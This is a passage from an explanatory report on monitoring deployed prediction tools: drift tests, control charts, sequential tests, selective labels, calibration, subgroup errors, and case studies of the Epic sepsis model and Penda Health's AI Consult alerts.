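No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the hospital's scores move upwards and the tool flags everyone in the top band.

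| Score band | Baseline | This week | Difference | ln(*p*/*q*) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 20% | 24% | +0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
| High (flagged) | 10% | 16% | +0.06 | 0.470 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | | 0.051 |

The index is about 0.05, and a common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.1 needs no action. But flags have risen from 200 to 320 a week, giving the nurses 60% more work. The index adds up changes across all the bands, while the nurses' workload depends on only one. The simple count in the hospital's plan would catch the change at once, because its upper threshold is 250 flags. If we work backwards as before, 320 flags would mean that about 328 patients were deteriorating each week instead of 100. That is hard to believe outside an epidemic, so the analyst should look for a fault first.

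An index of 0.05 is not due to chance here either. When nothing has changed, the index divided by (1/*n* + 1/*m*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this result to check experiments on websites. With 2,000 scores this week, 16,000 in an eight-week baseline and three bands, the index would exceed 0.0034 by chance only 5% of the time, and the observed value is 15 times that threshold.

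A fixed alarm value is too lax for large samples and too strict for small ones. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, using census records with 14 features, ten bands and an alarm value of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With ten bands and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so a slightly larger chance difference is enough to reach 0.2.

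Significance tests have the opposite weakness. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these tests are hard to use with the very large samples that banks have, because even tiny differences count as significant. They propose measuring the size of the difference instead. A hospital could use both methods and act only when a change is unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter on the wards.

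The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the scores without grouping them into bands. For each possible score, the analyst calculates the share of scores at or below it, both in the baseline and in this week's data. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. At the top of the low band, the shares are 70% and 60%, so the statistic is at least 0.10. With these sample sizes, chance alone produces a statistic above about 0.032 only 5% of the time, so the test would easily detect the change.

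This test suits a single continuous measurement, such as temperature, and moderate sample sizes. It is less sensitive to changes at the extremes of the distribution, and Dolin and colleagues prefer the Anderson-Darling test when rare values matter, as they do for a tool that looks for the sickest patients. Testing one input at a time can also miss a change in the relationship between inputs. For example, heart rate and blood pressure could each keep their usual distribution but no longer vary together as they did before.

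### Images and text

Analysts first use a neural network to turn each image or document into a shorter list of numbers, or use the deployed model's scores, because testing every pixel of a scan separately would be impractical. They then apply a two-sample test, which estimates how surprising the difference between two sets of cases would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods and found that two-sample tests that used a pre-trained classifier in this way performed best.

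One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses the average similarity between pairs of old images, between pairs of new ones and between mixed pairs. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. It should be close to zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the analyst pools the old and new images, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the statistic.

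Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then test it on images it has not seen. On a test set of 500 old and 500 new images, guessing would average 50% correct and would exceed about 52.6% only one time in 20, so a classifier that got 60% right would be strong evidence of change. The analyst can also look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new, which may suggest what changed.

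Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried three tests for detecting shifts on 130,486 images of the retina. Their model detected eye damage caused by diabetes, and its sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly affect its performance. They simulated such changes by drawing new images from particular subgroups. The classifier test worked best. With 500 training images and 500 test images, it always detected a shift in image quality or a shift towards patients with other illnesses. A shift in patients' sex, which people cannot see in these images, was much harder to detect, and it took 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time. When the new images were of worse quality than any in the original set, 150 images from each set were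 enough to detect the shift.

These sample sizes may not carry over to other systems. In experiments with satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger samples generally helped detect shifts, but how much they helped depended on the test, the model and the shift.

### Small changes that last

Suppose the flagged share rises from 10% to 11.5% and stays there, as it might in a bad influenza season. With 2,000 patients a week, the weekly share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.67 percentage points. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a weekly figure is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, or about two points here. After the rise, the weekly share would still fall within that limit in about three weeks out of four.

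A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations. If *x* is this week's flagged share in per cent, the analyst calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − 10 − 0.5)

and investigates when *S* reaches 3. The 0.5 is an allowance, which cancels out small fluctuations so that *S* keeps returning to zero in normal times. When the share is 11.5%, *S* grows by 1 each week and reaches its limit in the third.

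Real weeks vary, so the chart would take about three and a half weeks on average, compared with about four for the three-standard-deviation rule. The difference is larger for smaller changes, such as a rise to 11%, which the chart would detect in about seven weeks and the weekly rule in about 13. The chart would also raise a false alarm about once in 4,000 weeks, compared with about once in 370 for the weekly rule, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A large, sudden change, such as 320 flags in a week, would trigger both immediately.

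These figures assume that the baseline is exactly right and that weeks differ only by chance, but the mix of patients also changes. In one of the simulations in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, a chart designed to give one false alarm per 400 cases gave one per 267 without risk adjustment and close to one per 400 with it. The hospital could make a similar adjustment by comparing the flagged share with the share expected for its patients' ages and wards. However, a chart adjusted for age will not signal when the wards fill with older patients, even if the tool works worse for them.

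### False alarms and continuous checking

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm and the weekly chance falls to about 5%. Even with the correction, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of weekly checks is 93%. Each test also requires stronger evidence, so it will miss more real changes.

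Repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation of such a test with a 10% error rate. The test kept to that rate when it was used once. When it was repeated after every new batch of data, the share of simulation runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%, because each repetition was another chance to be wrong.

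Sequential tests remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. In a simple one for the hospital, the analyst starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.15 for each patient the tool flags and by 0.9833 for each patient it does not. If the true flagged share is 10%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.10 × 1.15 + 0.90 × 0.9833 = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. So the analyst can check after every patient, raise an alarm if the score reaches 20, and still have no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the share rises to 11.5%, the score will be about 11 after a typical week and 121 after two.

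The score shrinks to about a tenth of its value in each ordinary week. After an ordinary year, it would be so close to zero that it would take about another year of extra flags to recover. To address this weakness, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and acting when any test reaches its limit. If the hospital started one each week with a limit of 370, false alarms would be at least 370 weeks apart on average, and the rise to 11.5% would typically trigger an alarm in the third week. Starting new tests is close to what the cumulative-sum chart does when it returns to zero.

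Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same idea to a model's error rate instead of its inputs. They use past cases to put an upper bound on the original error rate, and recalculate a lower bound on the current rate as new outcomes arrive. They raise an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. This method ignores harmless changes, but it requires knowing the true outcomes. In their tests with distorted pictures of handwritten digits, moving the digit looked least serious to a person but was the only distortion that consistently harmed the model.

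*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harmful shifts without outcomes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it does so by training a second model to estimate the first one's errors. That may work for covariate shift, but it cannot detect pure concept drift, because the second model also learned from the old relation between readings and outcomes.

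Dolin and colleagues argue that health systems should base all monitoring on tests with stated error rates, instead of the occasional manual checks that are common now. They propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance larger than a set tolerance, and then looking for the groups affected. They reject several alternatives, including models that keep learning in use, because these need a steady supply of outcomes and leave no fixed version to audit. They also reject Bayesian change-point methods, which can show when a change happened but not which patients it affected.

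They argue convincingly for stated error rates, but their first test is of limited use because it checks whether the old and new distributions are identical. On a real ward they almost never are, so with enough patients even a valid test will almost always find a difference. Their test for lost performance avoids this problem by including a tolerance, but it needs outcome data that are often missing. They also assume that patients within each period are independent, which would not hold during an outbreak on a single ward.

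### Do drift alarms track lost accuracy?

If drift alarms usually meant lost accuracy, a hospital could act on them without waiting for outcomes. The evidence is mixed.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a condition higher than one without it, barely changed. Averages may have hidden some harm, since in simulated shifts between hospital sites the average measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual conditions were more sensitive. The test also needed a lot of data. With 4,000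 images it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer link between drift and harm. The researchers built a model to predict deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, and looked for drift without using outcomes. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, their monitor detected the shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test, the monitor detected no shift. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose changes they had reason to suspect, and mainly report accuracy for the shifts they detected. The results therefore do not show how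 often harmless shifts would trigger alarms in routine use.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on 14 shifts in data ranging from bank records to tissue images. Seven shifts were harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The other seven were harmless, and in one of them accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of batches with no shift. Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while staying right on known ones. This tends to be easier when the new cases are unfamiliar. They tried CALD on two models, TabICL and TabPFN. The results below are averaged over the shifts.

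| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

MMD detected harmful shifts mainly because it detected nearly all shifts. If one real shift in four were harmful, an MMD alarm would raise the probability of harm only from 25% to 27%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 10%. An alarm based on the model's confidence, which is far simpler to calculate, would raise the probability to 37%. CALD did better with one model and worse with the other, even though Nguyen and colleagues chose one of its settings using data from the known shifts.

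They also explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. A model's accuracy falls only if the cases it gets wrong become more common, but a test on inputs responds to changes among all cases. For example, if more young patients with simple conditions arrive, the inputs change but accuracy may improve.

Covariate shift can still be harmful. In the controlled experiments in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), changes in inputs alone significantly reduced accuracy for almost every model and dataset. Vaquet and Hinder (2026) report in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* that later work found only marginal losses on real datasets. These results may differ partly because of where the new inputs lie. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts towards cases that were rare in training from shifts towards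 cases that were absent, and predicts that a model will do badly on the absent cases. If the hospital started using its tool in maternity, it would face the second kind of shift. Such shifts also seem to be the easiest to detect, as Koch and colleagues found with their low-quality images.

Responding automatically to an alarm can make a model worse. Vaquet and Hinder generated 2,000 artificial data streams, each with one sudden change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and reset the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. This clearly helped when the change was severe, but when it was mild, models that kept learning without resets often did as well or better. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with more errors, since each reset discarded what the model had learned. Real changes are often gradual, so these results may not hold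 everywhere, but they are a good reason to have a person review an alarm before the model is reset.

Drift alarms are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect outcomes. Kore and colleagues recommend using them this way where expert labels are expensive, so that a hospital pays for a full evaluation only after its inputs have changed. But a hospital that checks outcomes only after an alarm might never notice concept drift, so it still needs the regular outcome checks in its plan.

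## Checking whether the recommendations are right

A tool can lose accuracy while its inputs and outputs look normal, so someone has to compare its recommendations with what happened. This can be hard because outcomes may take months to arrive, or a specialist may have to spend time establishing them. Sometimes the organisation's own decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome.

### Waiting for outcomes

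The simplest method is to store every recommendation, wait for the outcome and compare the two. How long this takes depends on the task. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Outcomes arrived within one to three days for a tool that predicted transfers to intensive care, but took up to two weeks for a sepsis tool and up to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

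Early outcomes can be misleading. Six months after a bank makes a batch of two-year loans, most of the loans with a final outcome are defaults, because few borrowers have repaid in full. An analyst should therefore include only cases old enough for either outcome to have occurred. If the hospital's tool predicts deterioration within three days, Friday's report can cover Monday's flags but not Thursday's.

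Within that limit, frequent checks find a failure sooner. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking a model after each new outcome, as economists have long done with forecasts. The analyst would need one of the sequential tests described earlier to limit false alarms.

Someone may also have to interpret the outcome. *Anna*, a platform that runs AI models on veterinary records, compares predictions with final diagnoses about every six months. A language model decides whether the two agree, and an expert reviews the disagreements. Staff also check some of the language model's other decisions by hand to find cases it wrongly marked as agreeing, which the expert review would miss.

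Waiting does not solve every problem. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that a tool looks less accurate the more harm it helps staff prevent.

### Selective labels

Outcomes are "selective labels" when an organisation can see them only for cases that received a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring, child welfare and content moderation.

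Lending provides unusually good evidence of how large the error can be. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues studied Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants it accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. The figure was 66% for the 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random, including some it would normally have refused. When the researchers tested a credit model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUROC was typically wrong by 0.12.

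An organisation's records may not reveal its model's mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts turns out well, so the organisation sees a perfect record however many good applicants the model rejects.

Accepting some cases at random, as Monedo did, is the most reliable remedy because it requires no assumption about why the lender refused the others. With 1,967 loans, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But this method is expensive, since about 1,300 of those loans went bad. In medicine or criminal justice, random decisions may also be unethical.

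A cheaper remedy is to give more weight to accepted cases that resemble refused ones. Suppose a bank has 2,000 applicants.

| Applicants' income | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults seen | Weight | Estimated defaults among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Irregular | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 | | 500 |

The weight is one divided by the chance of acceptance. The default rate is 16% among accepted applicants, but the weighted estimate for all applicants is 25%.

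This requires two assumptions, which De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. First, the decision must not depend on unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome. If loan officers accepted people with irregular incomes only after a reassuring interview, the people they refused would probably default more than 40% of the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that analysts cannot adjust for unrecorded information. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no comparable released defendants from whom to estimate their outcomes.

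Weighting did not improve the AUROC estimates for Monedo. The typical error was 0.128, slightly worse than with no correction. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.011 by filling in the missing outcomes. They drew an outcome for each refused applicant at random, using a credit score to set the odds, then calculated the model's accuracy and repeated the process many times. This assumes that the scores are roughly right for people who never received a loan, though in simulations even poor scores gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants. However, Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so unrecorded information probably had little effect on them. The method was less accurate in simulations where staff overrode the model for reasons missing from the data.

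*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 90 in every 100 while the other releases 70. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 70 missed their hearings. The analyst then compares that count with the number who missed hearings among the strict judge's 70. The comparison uses only released defendants, so all the outcomes are on record. It assumes that courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random, and it provides no information about defendants whom even the lenient judge detains.

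Expert judgment can fill in some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the human decision as the true outcome wherever experts almost always agree. They tried this on child-abuse hotline referrals concerning 47,305 children, where outcomes were known only if a call worker had passed the case on for investigation. It made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that workers confidently rejected. The method also assumes that experts agree because they are right, so it would treat a prejudice shared by call workers as the truth. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns predictions of neurological recovery, limits this risk by evaluating the model separately on cases with certain outcomes and cases where experts had to guess.

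Without any of these assumptions, an organisation can calculate only a range. The bank in the table saw 160 defaults and refused 1,000 people, so the default rate among all applicants could be from 8%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 58%, if none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains ranges when human decision-makers use unrecorded information, and gets a single figure only by making the same two assumptions as weighting. A wide range can still be useful. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to its cost, which could help a lender choose a few extra loans to approve.

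### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose the hospital's records did not reliably show who had deteriorated, and a doctor had to read each patient's notes to find out. At 15 minutes per patient, reading the notes of 2,000 patients a week would take 500 hours. The doctor could read a random sample instead.

If a share *p* of *n* sampled cases are real, the margin of error is about

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

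With 100 flagged patients and a measured precision of 30%, the margin of error is nine percentage points, so the true precision could plausibly be between 21% and 39%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

Detecting a decline is a slightly different problem. Power is the chance that a check will detect a change of a given size when the change is real. To have 80% power to detect a fall in precision from *p*₀ to *p*₁, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about

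*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

flagged patients. For a fall from 30% to 20%, that is 153, which is less than a week's flags. A fall from 30% to 25% takes about 640, or just over three weeks' flags. These figures treat the 30% baseline as exact. If the hospital had to estimate it from a sample of the same size, it would need about 293 patients in each sample to detect the larger fall.

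Missed cases are much harder to find. Only 40 of the 1,800 unflagged patients deteriorate, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two, and about one such sample in ten would contain none. Even 300 reviews would only narrow the number of missed patients to between about 10 and 70, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 86%.

Weighted sampling makes better use of the doctor's time. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed patients are among the 300 with scores just below the cut-off, and the other 10 are among the 1,500 with lower scores. The doctor could review 130 patients from the higher-scoring group and 170 from the lower. This would find about 14 missed patients on average, compared with seven in a simple random sample of 300. Each missed patient found in the higher group represents 2.3 patients (300/130), and each one found in the lower group represents 8.8 (1,500/170). The margin of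 error on the number missed falls from about 27 to 21, which would otherwise require a simple random sample of 460. The doctor still needs to review the lower group, because otherwise the hospital would never find patients whom the tool wrongly scored well below the cut-off.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when real cases are rare. If the doctor wrongly decided that 1% of the healthy unflagged patients had deteriorated, the estimated number of missed patients would rise from 40 to about 58, and estimated sensitivity would fall from 60% to 51%. A second doctor should therefore check every apparent miss. Neither doctor should know whether the tool flagged the patient, since knowing this could influence their judgement.

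### Estimating accuracy from the system's own confidence

Many systems give a confidence score with each answer, which an analyst can use to estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes a simple method in which the analyst groups past cases by confidence score and calculates the share of correct answers in each group. The analyst then assigns each new case the share for its group and averages these shares to estimate accuracy on the new cases.

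Risk scores make it even easier to estimate precision and sensitivity. Suppose the hospital's 200 flagged patients have an average score of 30% and the 1,800 others have an average of 2.2%. If those scores are right on average, about 60 flagged patients and 40 others will deteriorate. Estimated precision is then 30% (60 of 200) and estimated sensitivity is 60% (60 of 100).

The estimate fails when the scores no longer match the real risks. For example, the new treatment that halved the tool's precision would change neither the scores nor the estimate. Leest and colleagues note that such methods commonly assume a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones, relies on the same assumption.

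A model's confidence is also unreliable for unfamiliar cases, such as maternity patients scored by a tool trained on surgical patients. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) added a check that identifies images too far from the training data and does not rely on the model's confidence in them. Across 13 image-classification tasks, the check reduced the error in estimated accuracy by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method.

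Applying one correction to all the scores can also fail when the outcome is rare. If only 5% of patients deteriorate, the other 95% will largely determine the correction, and the scores of the 5% may stay wrong. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) corrects confidence separately for each class, and reports that combining several measures of confidence gave the most accurate estimates. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome rate and the inputs to change together, provided only a few inputs change.

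These estimates are most useful while an organisation waits for outcomes. A lender can estimate this year's default rate from its scores, then compare the estimate with actual defaults two years later. If the two differ widely, the lender should stop relying on its more recent estimates. Selective labels weaken this check because the lender can compare scores with outcomes only for people it accepted.

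### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out to be real, and likewise for other scores. To check this, an analyst groups cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out to be real. If a system gives 200 patients a risk of deterioration of about 30%, roughly 60 should deteriorate, though any number from 47 to 73 could easily be due to chance. If only 40 do, the system is overstating the risk.

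AUROC cannot detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a software fault halved every score, AUROC would stay the same, but far fewer patients would reach the cut-off for a flag.

Kopanitsa found that calibration usually worsened before ranking did. The study covered four systems over 18 to 24 months of use, with 68,000 to 1.24 million predictions per system. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. System A predicted deterioration, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis, and D used scans to predict harm within 30 days.

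| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is *b* in the equation

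ln(actual odds) = *a* + *b* ln(predicted odds).

Perfect calibration means *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A slope (*b*) below 1 means the scores are too extreme. For system A, *a* fell to −0.36 and *b* to 0.71. If both come from the same fitted line, patients with a score of 60% had an actual risk of about 48%, and patients with a score of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. A hospital that watched only AUROC would have seen a drop of 0.01 in the first six months and probably done nothing.

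Worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patients' demographics. In systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, unfinished laboratory tests and nursing records. This is a good reason to count missing results every week, as the hospital's plan does, because the count is available long before the outcomes. However, the study covers one organisation and does not identify the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether its results are typical. Staff may also have caused some of the decline in calibration by preventing the outcomes that the tools predicted.

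### Errors by subgroup

Small groups take much longer to assess. If a group supplies 10 flags a week, the hospital needs about 15 weeks to collect the 153 needed to reliably detect a fall in precision from 30% to 20%. Reviewing more notes will not shorten the wait, because the group has no more flags to review. Detecting a fall to 10% would take only about 34 flags, or under four weeks, so the hospital can look for very large failures sooner. The provider could detect smaller failures by pooling results from several hospitals, if the tool works similarly in each.

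Precision depends partly on how common deterioration is, so a difference in precision between groups does not always mean the tool is making an error. At the tool's usual error rates, precision is 30% in a group where 5% of patients deteriorate, but only 14% in a group where 2% do. The hospital should therefore also compare sensitivity and calibration, and check whether a score of 30% corresponds to the same risk in each group.

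The recorded outcomes may also be biased. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, they will diagnose fewer of its illnesses, and the tool will seem to miss fewer illnesses in that group than it does. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that routine data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests reviewing some records in detail or running a dedicated study. Selective labels make the comparison harder still, because a lender cannot determine differences in error rates between groups without further assumptions about the people it refused, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021).

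### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, also supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

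Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but researchers found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals or patients. His criticism is fair, because a hospital gains little from an alert about sepsis its doctors have already noticed.

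Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, show how much the measured performance of sepsis alerts depends on the time window. They studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. When any sepsis during the visit counted, the alerts caught 41% of cases with a precision of 31%. When only sepsis within six hours counted, they caught 14.7% with a precision of 7.6%.

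Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits in another health system. The table gives both studies' results under Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition.

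| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | Set at 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | Set at 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new version is clearly better, but at these thresholds most of its alerts are still false. It also looks better when judged over a whole hospital stay than over the next few hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many evaluations judge the model once per patient, for example by the patient's highest score. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score, precision fell to between 2% and 4%.

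The 60% sensitivity is also a favorable estimate. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those count as missed, sensitivity there was about 42%.

Selective labels also affect these studies. Sepsis-3 depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss. An alert can also prompt those orders, which can make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this effect. Dutta and colleagues avoided it because no clinician saw the scores. Their AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions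 they used. They detected no drift in five and a half months, a shorter period than Kopanitsa covered.

The subgroup results show how easy cases can raise an overall figure. AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Only 36 patients in the "multiracial or other" category had sepsis, so the plausible range for that group's AUROC, 0.85 to 0.94, was too wide to rule out a difference in either direction.

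Results also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill. Wong and colleagues likewise found weaker results at specialist centres. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Dutta and colleagues report that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital cannot treat scores as probabilities when choosing a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, and only checking outcomes on its own wards would have revealed this.

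## Measuring what the recommendations do to decisions and people

Checking outcomes shows whether a flag was right, but a correct flag helps a patient only if someone sees it and responds in time. Most of the steps between a recommendation and its effect on people happen outside the model.

### From flag to outcome

The hospital can measure each link of the chain separately. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies to the flags that got past the previous link.

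| Link | What the hospital measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Flags on ward screens, compared with flags in the tool's log | 95% |
| Noticed | Flags that a nurse opens within 30 minutes | 80% |
| Followed or overridden | The nurse's recorded decision, with a reason for each override | 75% followed |
| Acted on | Patients who get an examination, test or treatment in time | 90% |
| Outcome changed | Deteriorations prevented, compared with similar patients whose flags nobody saw | 40% |

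Multiplying the shares gives about 20%, so the tool prevents about 12 of the 60 deteriorations it correctly predicts each week. If nurses noticed every flag within half an hour, the tool would prevent about 15. The hospital would get the same result by raising the tool's sensitivity from 60% to 75%, which would probably be much harder. The calculation assumes that nurses respond the same way to real cases and false alarms. Experienced nurses probably override more of the false alarms, in which case the tool prevents more than 12.

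Staff can count the first four links from records, but measuring the last one requires a comparison group.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, measured whether its AI tool's alerts changed clinicians' decisions. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decision as it is. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last alert was still red. It also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

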